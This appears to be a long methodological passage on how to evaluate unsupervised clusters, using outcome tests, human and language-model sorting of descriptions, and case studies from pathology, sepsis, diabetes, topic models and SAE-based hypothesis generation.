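Parisini and colleagues first train a network to predict an outcome. When they measure similarity between directions, they give more weight to directions that change the network's prediction, especially where the prediction is uncertain. In 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, frustration was higher on the round Earth with this weighting ($p=0.005$). Without the weighting, there was no significant difference.

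They also studied concept bottleneck models, which predict an outcome using only concepts that people have supplied, somewhat like a pathologist restricted to an official list of cues. In 600 simulated data sets, these models were less accurate when a missing concept conflicted with the known ones than when it agreed with them. An unrestricted network was about equally accurate in both cases, so the conflict had not made the task itself harder.

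One test used 28,000 real news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both increase with the intensity of the emotion. A model with only the concepts of positive and negative sentiment showed more frustration than one that also had the concept of intensity. A second test, on photographs of gulls and terns, gave a similar result.

These results are encouraging but preliminary. In both real tests, $p$ was 0.0488, which overstates the evidence because it came from ten rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training data. The researchers also chose the missing concept in advance because it conflicted with the other two. The tests therefore show that adding a known missing concept can reduce frustration, but they leave open whether the method can find a concept nobody has thought of.

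The sign rule can also mislead, at least when applied to ordinary correlations. Suppose an image contains three types of cell, whose shares add up to 100%. When one share rises the others tend to fall, so all three correlations can be negative, which counts as frustrated under the rule. But no concept is missing, because any two shares determine the third. The rule can also miss a very important concept. If the travellers' depths extend to the centre of the Earth, the two distances have a slight positive correlation of about 0.14. All the signs are then consistent, although depth has an even larger effect.

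Still, the idea suggests checking whether experts disagree with each other because their shared categories leave something out. Suppose pathologists judge type X by large nuclei and disordered glands, which usually occur together. A property of the surrounding tissue that they have no name for might make glands more disordered and nuclei smaller. Where that property was strong, the two cues would conflict, and pathologists who weighted them differently would disagree. Their disagreements would look like carelessness, even though the unnamed property caused them.

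If clusters A and B track such a property, the pathologists should disagree more often in one cluster than in the other. Suppose 24 of their 30 disagreements are in cluster B. If disagreements were equally likely in both clusters, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 times. But 80 of the 100 images in B come from Hospital 2, and that hospital's slides may be harder to read, so the evaluators should compare the two clusters' disagreement rates within each hospital. If the difference remains, the pathologists could start looking for the missing concept in those 24 images.

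## Test the clusters on outcomes that neither side was shown

The pathologists' level of agreement with clusters A and B could mean that the pathologists were far more accurate than the algorithm, or that the algorithm was always right and the pathologists shared many errors. Asking the same people to sort more images wouldn't show which explanation is correct. An outcome test might help, because it compares both sortings with a fact that neither the algorithm nor the pathologists had seen, which for the 200 tissue images is whether each patient's cancer returned within five years.

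The stated aim was to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and recurrence can show which sorting does that better. It can't settle whether a given tumour is type X or type Y, because some dangerous tumours never return and some mild ones do. Even a perfect sorting would therefore predict recurrence only partly.

The most useful images are those on which the two sides disagree. Suppose pathologists expect type X to recur more often, and the evaluators have matched X with cluster A. More recurrences among the 40 images in cluster A that Pathologist 1 called Y than among the 40 in cluster B that Pathologist 1 called X would favour the algorithm, and fewer would favour the pathologist.

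### How to run the test

The evaluators should do the following:

1. Name the outcome, the follow-up period and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Keep the outcome out of the clustering, including the choice of measurements, settings and number of clusters, and hide it from the raters.
3. Fix the clusters, then assign new patients to them, for example by nearest centre, without clustering again.
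4. Compare outcomes between the clusters, then compare them again among patients to whom the experts gave the same label.
5. Repeat the comparison within each hospital.

Naming the outcome before testing keeps evaluators from searching for one that makes the clusters look good. If they test many outcomes, some will be associated with the clusters by chance, just as when they test many recorded circumstances.

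The evaluators can start with the original 200 patients. Because the clustering never used recurrence, testing on them avoids the inflated results that a supervised model would get on its own training data. The evaluators still need new patients to show that the boundary between A and B holds beyond the original group.

Watson recommends a standard that the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity, under which passing a test supports a hypothesis only if the test would probably have exposed flaws in the hypothesis. He thinks researchers rarely hold unsupervised methods to this standard, partly because suitable tests are not well developed. Comparing outcomes between clusters is a severe test for some flaws but not for others.

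### Two results that look almost the same

In one version of the example, 39 of the 100 patients in cluster A have a recurrence, compared with 21 of the 100 in cluster B. Cluster A comes mostly from Hospital 1 and cluster B mostly from Hospital 2, so the evaluators also split the results by hospital:

| Recurrences, first version | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 36 of 80 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 39 of 100 |
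| Cluster B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 21 of 100 |

The overall difference of 18 percentage points is almost three standard errors, and well above the 13 points that the evaluators set as evidence of a real difference. But there is no difference within any hospital, so the cluster doesn't help predict recurrence for someone who already knows the patient's hospital. The average difference within hospitals has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so the data also rule out the 20-point difference that would have changed treatment. A and B therefore do not meet the evaluators' stated aim.

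The overall comparison was unlikely to reveal this flaw. Even if the clusters added nothing, true recurrence rates of 45% and 15% at the two hospitals would produce an overall difference of more than 13 points in nearly 80% of samples.

Types X and Y could also pass only because their images came from different mixes of hospitals. If two-thirds of the X images came from Hospital 1, and only the hospital affected recurrence, about 35% of X patients and 25% of Y patients would have a recurrence. The evaluators should therefore compare the pathologists' types within each hospital too.

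Now suppose that there is one more recurrence in cluster A and one fewer in cluster B:

| Recurrences, second version | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 100 |
| Cluster B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 20 of 100 |

The difference is 20 points at both hospitals. Neither result would be convincing alone, because each hospital has only 20 patients in its smaller cluster. The average of the two differences has a 95% interval from about 5 to 35 points. The clusters pass the test, although the true difference could still be smaller than the doctors wanted.

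The evaluators also compare the clusters among patients with the same type, according to Pathologist 1:

| Recurrences, second version | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 24 of 60 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Cluster B | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

Clusters A and B predict recurrence equally well in both types, with an average difference of 20 percentage points and an interval from about 7 to 33. Once the cluster is known, the type does not improve the prediction. Among the 80 patients on whom the algorithm and Pathologist 1 disagree, 16 of the 40 in cluster A had a recurrence, compared with 8 of the 40 in cluster B. On these images, the algorithm predicted recurrence better than Pathologist 1 did, even though its kappa with each pathologist was only 0.20.

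Before concluding that pathologists can't judge risk, the evaluators should find out how doctors treated these patients. Overall, 32% of X patients and 28% of Y patients had a recurrence. Suppose that 48% of X patients would have had a recurrence without chemotherapy, but doctors gave it to all of them because of the diagnosis, and it prevented a third of those recurrences. That would leave 32%, and X would look barely riskier than Y because doctors had acted on the pathologists' judgement. Nobody has treated patients according to A and B, so the difference between the clusters hasn't been reduced in this way. Comparing patients who had the same treatment would help, and data from a trial that assigned treatment at random would be better.

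### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

A study of knee X-rays, used as a case study in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, shows how an outcome can expose something missing from an expert scale. Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Their extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grade may miss something inside the knee.

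In 2021, Emma Pierson and others tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict pain from X-rays. The network learned from 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients, each covering one knee at one visit. The team then tested it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 other patients. Pain scores ran from 0 to 100, and Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The team calculated how much of this gap remained between patients with the same severity, measured in each way:

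| Measure of severity | Variation in pain explained | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.6 points |
| Radiologists' grade | 10% | 9.7 points |
| Network's prediction | 16% | 6.1 points |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network for 43%. When the team used both to predict pain, the network's score still improved the prediction, but the grade no longer added anything significant. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those with worse network scores were more likely to be in severe pain later.

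The team tested other explanations for the network's advantage. The network kept its advantage when they cut its score into five levels, so the advantage did not come only from having a finer score than the five-level grade. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, which recognising patients' race alone would not explain. They found no sign that it relied on features specific to one recruitment site. A network trained without Black patients reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

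This was supervised learning, so the test is only partly like one for clusters. The network was trained on other patients' pain scores, whereas radiologists grade visible damage and don't try to predict pain. The team reduced this advantage by using the training data to convert each grade into a predicted pain score. The network was also trained to predict the radiologists' grades, which may partly explain why the grade added nothing to its predictions. Even so, the X-rays clearly contained information about pain that the grade didn't capture, and the team could not identify which features of the knee carried it. Scoring the network by its agreement with radiologists would have counted some of that information as error.

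The result depends on treating patients' reports of pain as the right standard, but outcomes can be biased too. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* also cites a finding by Obermeyer and others that using health costs as a measure can put Black patients at a disadvantage. If a group gets less care for the same illness, its costs are lower, and a model that predicts costs perfectly will rank its members as healthier than they are. Recurrence can be biased in a similar way. If Hospital 1 scans every patient each year and Hospital 2 scans only those with symptoms, Hospital 1 will record more recurrences even if the cancers behave identically.

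### Four types of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, looked for subtypes among 20,189 patients at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania. They used 29 facts recorded within six hours of arrival, such as age, blood pressure and liver enzymes, and a version of k-means that combines many runs on resampled data. It produced four clusters:

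- α patients had the fewest abnormal results.
- β patients were older, with more chronic illness and kidney problems.
- γ patients had more inflammation and lung problems.
- δ patients had more liver problems and dangerously low blood pressure.

Within 28 days, 5% of α patients and 40% of δ patients had died. Seymour and colleagues then clustered a later set of 43,086 patients from the same hospitals. Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, tested the four types on 48,246 hospital visits in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo, by assigning each patient to the nearest of the original cluster centres. The share of patients who died within 28 days was:

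| Patients | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, original clusters | 5% | 13% | 24% | 40% |
| Pennsylvania, later patients clustered again | 9% | 11% | 9% | 29% |
| Stockholm, nearest original centre | 5% | 13% | 19% | 33% |
| Oxford, nearest original centre | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Oslo, nearest original centre | 10% | 19% | 18% | 44% |

δ is the deadliest type in every row, which is good evidence that it marks high-risk patients. The evidence for γ as a separate level of risk is much weaker. Its death rate fell from 24% to 9% in the later Pennsylvania data, the same as for α.

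The clusters themselves did not replicate well. Yoon and colleagues also ran the clustering from scratch in each city and compared the result with the assignments to the original centres. Kappa was only 0.32 to 0.40, and the ARI was 0.21 to 0.27. The replication wasn't exact, because they had to replace two blood measurements with similar ones and three of the 29 variables were missing in Oslo. They also looked only for four clusters, and a different number might have replicated better. Still, one would expect much closer agreement if the four types were clearly separate.

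The different death rates don't show that these are four natural types. Yoon and colleagues point out that almost any way of dividing such data would produce groups with different death rates. Seymour and colleagues had chosen the 29 variables partly for their known links with the onset or outcome of sepsis, so knowledge about who tends to die had influenced the algorithm's input, even though that input didn't include who died.

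Two different groupings of the same patients can also both predict death. In Oslo, the locally derived clusters had death rates of 9%, 25%, 30% and 35%, although they agreed poorly with the original types. Researchers in the Netherlands applied several published classifications to 522 intensive-care patients with sepsis. About 44% of δ patients died in hospital, compared with 30% of all the patients. A separate classification, based on three substances in the blood, put patients into a high-inflammation group with 38% mortality and a low-inflammation group with 20%. Yet more than a third of the δ patients were in the low-inflammation group. Predicting death therefore doesn't show, on its own, which classification, if either, describes the disease correctly.

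Other replications are also mixed. *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes*, a reanalysis of a large trial, found no difference in long-term mortality between the four types. *Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort* derived its own four clusters from about 1,000 patients, with hospital mortality ranging from 16% to 34%. The cluster with the highest mortality had frequent pneumonia and bloodstream infections, which does not match Seymour and colleagues' description of δ.

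For doctors, it matters more whether the clusters add to the tools they already have. Seymour and colleagues found that dividing patients into four equal groups by an existing severity score gave a range of death rates similar to that of the clusters. If the aim is only to predict death, that score may be enough.

Response to treatment would be a better test, because doctors could act on it. Seymour and colleagues simulated versions of a trial of early goal-directed therapy, a protocol for treating septic shock, with different mixes of the four types. With the original mix, the simulated trials never found a benefit. When α patients made up the majority, 35% of the trials found one, and when δ patients made up half, more than 60% found harm. Changing the mix of severity groups instead had a smaller effect, so here the clusters seem to add information beyond severity. But when the team tested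 directly whether the effect of treatment differed between clusters, the result was significant in only one of three trials, and they did not correct for multiple tests. A new trial that randomly assigned patients to treatment within each cluster would provide much stronger evidence.

### Clusters compared with their own measurements

Research on diabetes helps explain why a cluster can predict an outcome without being a distinct disease. In 2018, Ahlqvist and colleagues proposed five subtypes of adult diabetes. One consists of patients with a particular antibody, and k-means found the other four from age at diagnosis, body-mass index, blood sugar and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. Patients in the "severe insulin-resistant" cluster had a very high risk of kidney disease.

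These clusters have replicated much better than the sepsis types. *Cluster Analysis in Diabetes Research*, a 2025 review, reports that many studies have found the same major subtypes. *Diverse combination of factors associated with the development of diabetic kidney disease* found them in a Japanese registry, where the insulin-resistant cluster again had the most kidney events.

Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, also reproduced the clusters, using data from a trial with 4,351 participants. They then compared the clusters with simple clinical facts:

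- **Rising blood sugar.** The clusters explained 8% of the variation in how patients' blood sugar changed over time. Age at diagnosis alone explained 9%.
- **Kidney disease.** The clusters differed in how many patients developed it, but a measure of kidney function at the start was a better predictor. After the team adjusted for that measure, they found no evidence of a difference between clusters.
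- **Choice of drug.** The team used the trial to predict which of three drugs would work best for each patient, either from the patient's cluster or from sex, age, body-mass index and blood sugar. They tested both methods in a second trial, which had assigned drugs at random, by checking whether patients did better if they had happened to receive a drug that the method favoured. The method based on the four simple facts worked better.

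In *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features* (2021), Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues did a larger test with 114,231 Swedish patients and nine routine measurements. They used concordance, the share of pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies first, so guessing scores 0.5. Four clusters scored 0.66 for predicting death, while a standard regression on the nine measurements scored 0.77. The clusters' improvement over guessing was therefore only about 60% of the regression's.

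Cluster labels lose information, as does any division of a scale into categories. Patients aged 56 and 75 may both be in the "older" cluster, although their risks are very different.

Lugner and colleagues also looked for signs that the clusters were separate. As the number of clusters rose from one to ten, the k-means sum of squares fell smoothly, with no bend to suggest a natural number of clusters. Artificial data drawn from a single normal distribution with the same correlations produced a very similar curve. The silhouette score never rose above 0.15. They argue that similar clusters appear in different countries because the measurements are related in similar ways everywhere, so k-means divides the continuum in similar places.

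This is good evidence against distinct types in those nine measurements, but it doesn't fully refute the original proposal, because Ahlqvist's clusters partly depend on insulin production and insulin resistance, and Lugner and colleagues had no direct measures of either.

It is also a little unfair to reject a cluster because the measurements used to form it predict outcomes better. The cluster label is calculated from those measurements, so it adds no information. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the measurements will always predict at least as well, even if the types are real. The measurements are therefore the better choice for a hospital that wants the best prediction, but their advantage doesn't show whether a disease has distinct types. The comparison with a single cloud is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know that.

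Clusters are also practical because one label is easy to remember and can serve several purposes. Whether this convenience justifies the lost accuracy depends on how much the clusters differ. *Cohort profile of the Heidelberg study on diabetes and complications HEIST-DiC* notes, among the unresolved questions, that some of the absolute differences between the diabetes subtypes are only marginal.

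The clusters passed their test in the second version of the tissue example. Even so, doctors should use a continuous risk score if an image's distances to the centres of A and B predict recurrence better than its label does.

### Clusters with no later event to predict

Many clusters have no later outcome, such as recurrence or death, to test them against. For example, an algorithm might group words by how people use them in sentences, but nothing happens to a word later that would show whether the groups are good. In such cases, Vlachos argues in *Evaluating unsupervised learning for natural language processing tasks*, evaluators should use the clusters in a task and measure how well they work there.

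Vlachos's example is part-of-speech tagging, or labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. An unsupervised tagger gives words arbitrary numbers, which researchers usually score by comparing them with linguists' labels. Like Hennig, Vlachos doubts that the known classes are the right standard, because the numbers might correspond just as well to some other division of words. Researchers sometimes even merge the linguists' 45 categories into 17 to suit the algorithm being tested.

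He describes an experiment in which Van Gael and others fed the output of three versions of a tagger into a program that divides sentences into phrases. They also scored each version against the linguists' labels:

| Version | Distance from linguists' labels (lower is better) | Purity of clusters | Score on dividing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.19 | 69.4 | 91.0 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 51.8 | 90.0 |
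| 3 | 3.74 | 62.0 | 90.3 |

The version furthest from the linguists' labels was the most useful. Van Gael and others noticed that purity, the degree to which each cluster contains only one part of speech, was a better guide to usefulness. They suggested that mixing verbs with adverbs does more harm than splitting verbs into several clusters. Three versions are too few to establish this, and their usefulness differed by only one point. But Vlachos cites a second group, which used the output of several taggers to help guide another program and also found that better agreement with linguists didn't make that program work better.

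Vlachos accepts that comparing clusters with linguists' labels is simpler and still useful during development. Tests that use the clusters in another program take more work, and their results are harder to compare because they also depend on that program. These tests may also rely on expert judgement. When the task is dividing sentences into phrases, for example, researchers normally score the result against phrases that people have marked. Such a test shows that the clusters help with a second human task, which is weaker evidence than an observed outcome such as recurrence.

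Animals' calls allow a more independent test. An algorithm can group recorded calls by their sound, and researchers can then play the calls back and watch what the animals do. In the best-known example, published in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys in Kenya through a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was near. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into trees after a leopard call, look up after an eagle call and look down after a snake call. People had sorted those calls by the predator that prompted them, but the same test works for clusters from an algorithm, even if people can't hear the difference.

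If the calls don't prompt such obvious reactions, researchers can play different calls from one cluster until an animal stops responding, then play either a new call from the same cluster or a call from another one. A stronger response to the other cluster suggests the animal hears a difference. Suppose 10 of 12 animals respond more strongly to the call from the other cluster. If they couldn't tell the clusters apart, a result at least this strong would occur about 2% of the time.

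The researchers need many recordings from each cluster, made in several places and from several callers. If they play the same two recordings to all 12 animals, the animals may be responding to something peculiar to those recordings, such as background noise or one caller's voice. The evaluators of the tissue images compare patients within hospitals for the same reason.

A lack of response is harder to interpret. The animals may hear the difference but have no reason to react to it, especially if the call comes from a loudspeaker at the wrong time of day or with no other animal in sight. Before concluding that a cluster means nothing to them, the researchers should check that the same animals, under the same conditions, respond to the difference between two calls they are known to distinguish.

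## Describe the clusters in words and test the descriptions

In the second version of the tissue example, clusters A and B predicted recurrence at both hospitals, but nobody can yet say how the images in A differ from those in B. A description might help biologists look for a cause. It might also reveal a problem, for instance that the images differ in the stain and not in the tumour.

People can write a plausible description of almost any group of items, including a random one. Evaluators should therefore test a description by having someone else use it.

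### Sorting new items from the description

The test has four steps:

1. Set some images from each cluster aside.
2. Show other images, with their cluster labels, to a pathologist, who describes how A differs from B.
3. Give the description to readers who have not seen the clusters.
4. Ask them to sort the images that were set aside, and compare the result with the algorithm's clusters.

The images set aside should consist of ten from cluster A and ten from cluster B at each hospital, so that a description such as "the background is pinker" can't succeed just by identifying the hospital.

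Suppose a reader sorts 28 of the 40 images correctly, 14 from each cluster. Someone who guessed would do this well less than 1% of the time, so the description captures some difference between the clusters. Its precision, the share of images the reader calls A that are in A, is 0.70, and so is its recall, the share of A images that the reader calls A. Several readers should take the test. If they sort the images differently, the description is probably vague.

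Even a description that passes may be a poor substitute for the cluster. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, proved a limit on how far the two can differ in predicting an outcome. Let $S$ be the difference in outcome rates between items inside and outside the cluster, and let $\hat S$ be the difference between items that fit the description and items that don't. Then

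$$|\hat S-S|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(q,\hat q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of items outside the cluster and $\hat q$ is the share that don't fit the description. Here the right-hand side is $0.3/0.5=0.6$. The recurrence rates in A and B differ by only 0.2, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the description predicts recurrence at all. For that, precision and recall would both have to be above 0.90.

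That is the worst case. If the patients whose images readers misplace have the same recurrence rate as the rest of their cluster, 34% of the patients described as A will have a recurrence, compared with 26% of the others. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 8, and the evaluators would need about six times as many patients to detect it.

In a simpler test, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025, *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*) showed readers the titles of prominent papers and journals from a cluster and asked which of four labels belonged to it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Readers chose correctly for 78–90% of clusters, depending on the field, when a language model had written the labels, and for 70–94% when the labels were lists of keywords.

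These scores are probably too high. The language model had seen the same titles when it wrote the labels, so readers weren't applying the labels to new items. The wrong answers also came from random clusters in the same field, and labels from the most similar clusters would have been harder to rule out. The readers, who were members of the research team, reported that when they used keyword lists, they mostly looked for words that also appeared in the titles, which they could do without understanding the topic.

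### Finding the intruder

Researchers who use topic models often judge a topic by its most probable words. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and others turned this into a test called word intrusion. They showed people the top words of a topic mixed with one word from outside it, such as "nurse, clinic, harbour, patient, dose, surgeon". Most people will pick out "harbour" if the topic's words belong together. Otherwise they have to guess, and will be right one time in six. Chang and others found that the models that predicted text best tended to have topics that people found harder to interpret.

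Intruder tests are slow and expensive, so most researchers now use automated coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur near each other. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 16,917 philosophy of science articles. They trained six types of topic model and asked philosophy students to find the one intruder among five words.

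Top2Vec's topics made the least sense to the students, who found only 69% of the intruders, even though its coherence scores were the highest of any model type (0.72–0.80). The students found 90% of the intruders for BERTopic, which had the second-lowest coherence scores (0.52–0.62).

In the intruder test, an intruder is harder to spot if its meaning is close to that of the other words, so one model can get easier questions than another. In this study the effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in accuracy, and adjusting for it did not change the ranking of the models. The test also can't show whether two topics are the same, so Prouteau and colleagues added a second test, in which students saw eight words and had to say whether they came from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec did best on this test, although the students agreed with each other much less than on the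 first (a kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.69).

### What keywords leave out

A list of words can also misrepresent the documents it came from. *Comparing Human-Perceived Cluster Characteristics through the Lens of CIPHE* (Eklund, Forsman and Drewes, 2025) tested CIPHE, a method that lets people read the documents themselves. Each participant got ten documents from a cluster, named their common theme, marked any that didn't fit, and rated the group on questions such as whether it provokes negative emotion. Other participants saw only ten keywords, one of them an intruder, and answered the same rating questions.

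The study covered 21 clusters of news articles, Wikipedia biographies and Yelp reviews, with three ratings for each. The two groups' answers differed significantly in 31 of the 63 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about three. For example, one news cluster was about a terror threat that led to a Taylor Swift concert being cancelled. Its keywords included "tickets", "stadium" and "fans", so the people who saw only the keywords had little reason to find it upsetting.

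Keywords also failed to show what some clusters were about. One cluster contained reviews of Reading Terminal Market, a food market in Philadelphia. Its keywords included "reading", "terminal" and "market" as separate words, and it got the lowest intruder score, although people who read the reviews found it highly coherent. For a cluster of women writers, eight people who saw the keywords named it "Education", and only one mentioned women. Even among the names given by people who read the biographies, only about a third mentioned women.

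Across 58 clusters, the share of documents that readers thought belonged correlated at 0.47 with the best of three automated coherence scores, and at 0.60 to 0.65 with the silhouette, which uses no keywords. Readers who agreed about which documents belonged often gave the cluster different names. It is therefore better to judge a description by whether two people would sort items the same way than by whether they use similar words.

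CIPHE has a serious gap, because participants see only documents from the cluster and so can't check whether a name also fits documents outside it. Participants rated a leftover group of Yelp reviews, which the clustering algorithm had not fitted anywhere else, as more coherent than the cluster of vet reviews. Most of the leftover reviews were about restaurants, so "restaurant reviews" seemed a good name, but it also fitted most of the reviews outside the group. Eklund and colleagues suggest telling participants what the whole collection has in common. Asking participants to sort documents from outside the cluster as well would directly test whether a name distinguishes the cluster from the rest of the collection.

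### ProxAnn

Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, designed a test that is close to how social scientists use topics. They find a category in some documents and then apply it to others. Each person works on one topic, in three steps:

1. **Label.** Read seven documents that the model associates with the topic, along with its 15 top words, and write a name for the category.
2. **Fit.** Read seven more documents, which range from strongly to weakly associated with the topic, and rate from 1 to 5 how well each fits the category.
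3. **Rank.** Put those seven documents in order of how well they represent the category.

The team used 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. They tested eight topics from each of three models on each collection, with at least three people per topic after removing careless ones. They also made six reference clusters from Wikipedia's own categories, to check that people could do the task when a clear category existed. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle several raters and ordered scales:

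| Collection | Model | Fit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Mallet | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia | BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Legislation | Mallet | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Legislation | CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Legislation | BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Reference clusters | – | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Hoyle and colleagues interpret low agreement as a sign of a poor topic, since people agreed well on the reference clusters. They found that topics with low agreement tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. Their interpretation is convincing for Wikipedia, but the reference clusters also came from Wikipedia, so they don't show that people recruited online can apply a clear category to legislation. Some of the low agreement on bills may come from readers who don't know enough about tax credits or employment law. A reference set made from known categories of bills would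 help to distinguish poor topics from readers' lack of knowledge.

People's judgements also matched the model's own scores best for Mallet, a version of a method that is more than 20 years old. On Wikipedia, people's ratings for several BERTopic topics were negatively correlated with the model's scores.

### Using language models as readers

Hoyle and colleagues then had language models do the same three steps, except that in the last step the models compared two documents at a time. To judge whether a model could replace a person, they left out one person at a time and checked whether the model or that person agreed more closely with the remaining people. The model could win this comparison even if it agreed with them slightly less than the person did.

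In comparisons of answers on individual documents, the best models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. On the fit step, for example, the probability that GPT-4o mini was at least as good as a randomly chosen person was 0.56 for Wikipedia and 0.65 for legislation. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.22 and 0.30.

The higher figure for legislation may be due less to GPT-4o mini's ability than to the people's lower agreement with each other on bills, which makes it easier for a model to be as close to the group as one of its members.

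The models were less reliable for ranking whole topics from best to worst. The correlation between their rankings and people's was below 0.5 in almost every case, although a single person did no better (0.09 to 0.41). The usual automated coherence score had a correlation of about zero or slightly below. Hoyle and colleagues point out that their method replaces only one annotator, while disagreement among several is one of the best signs of a bad topic. The people in the study were not experts, and all the texts were in English.

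Another problem with clusters that people can't interpret is that a language model chosen as a reader because it agrees with people may also miss what they miss. In the earlier example, an algorithm that copied the pathologists' shared mistakes agreed with them more often than a perfect algorithm did. Testing for agreement with people would likewise favour a language model that misreads a description the way they do.

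More capable models won't solve this as long as evaluators select them for resembling people. The algorithm has already assigned every test image to A or B, so evaluators can check whether a description fits a cluster by scoring a model directly against those assignments, even though they may have no way to check whether the cluster itself is right. They need human participants only to test whether people can use the description too.

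The opposite error is also possible, because a model may represent the images much as the clustering algorithm does, especially if the algorithm used the output of a similar network. The model might then separate A from B with almost any description. As a control, the evaluators should give the same model a description of some unrelated difference and see how well it sorts the images. If it does just as well, its success is not evidence for the original description.

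### Naming what an algorithm has noticed

Researchers have also used descriptions to turn an algorithm's patterns into hypotheses. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict whether US judges would jail defendants before trial, using only the defendants' mug shots. The network accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Age, race, skin colour and facial features already known to psychologists explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions, so it had found something else in the photos.

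To find out what the network was detecting in the faces, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except in the network's prediction, because real faces differ in too many irrelevant ways. They showed the pairs to people recruited online, who guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail and then learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. The participants then described the difference in words, and many named the same feature, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call "well-groomed". Other people rated real mug shots for this feature, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

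The researchers then generated new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, "heavy-faced". Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters. They differed by 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

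Ludwig and Mullainathan did not name the features themselves, because they might have projected their own ideas onto the faces. Evaluators of tissue images should take the same precaution. They could also generate pairs of artificial images that differ only in how strongly they belong to A, although the visible differences might then come from the image generator rather than the tumours.

This network was supervised, since it learned from judges' decisions. The results don't prove that grooming influences judges, because grooming could be associated with something else they notice. In another experiment, people who played the role of judge were more likely to detain defendants whose photographs the researchers had altered to look less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. That makes a causal effect more plausible, although the participants weren't judges.

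### Hypotheses from SAE features

Movva and colleagues automated the process for text. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts and selected the features that best predicted an outcome. For each feature, a language model described what the texts that strongly activated it had in common. A second language model then marked which new texts fitted each description, so the final test used the descriptions instead of the features.

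They produced 20 hypotheses for each of three data sets: headlines with clicks, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in Congress with the speaker's party. On new texts, 45 of the 60 were significant predictors even after accounting for the other hypotheses and for multiple tests. The three comparison methods each produced 20 to 24 that were significant. Among the findings, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer.

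The count of 45 overstates the variety of the findings. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses about restaurant reviews are different ways of saying that the customer complained about staff or service. Language models also both wrote the descriptions and applied them, so these results don't show whether people would apply them the same way.

The study also shows how much the wording of a description matters. For each of 20 features from the restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. The median score was 0.79 for each feature's best description and 0.53 for its worst. Together, the best descriptions explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the worst explained 61%. For one feature, the description "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variation, while a vaguer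 one about restaurants responding to complaints explained almost none.

Half of the test texts activated the feature strongly and half weakly, so a description that fitted every text, such as "is a restaurant review", would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The typical worst description scored below this baseline, and 0.79 is only 0.12 above it. The test also left out texts that activated the feature moderately, which are probably the hardest to classify.

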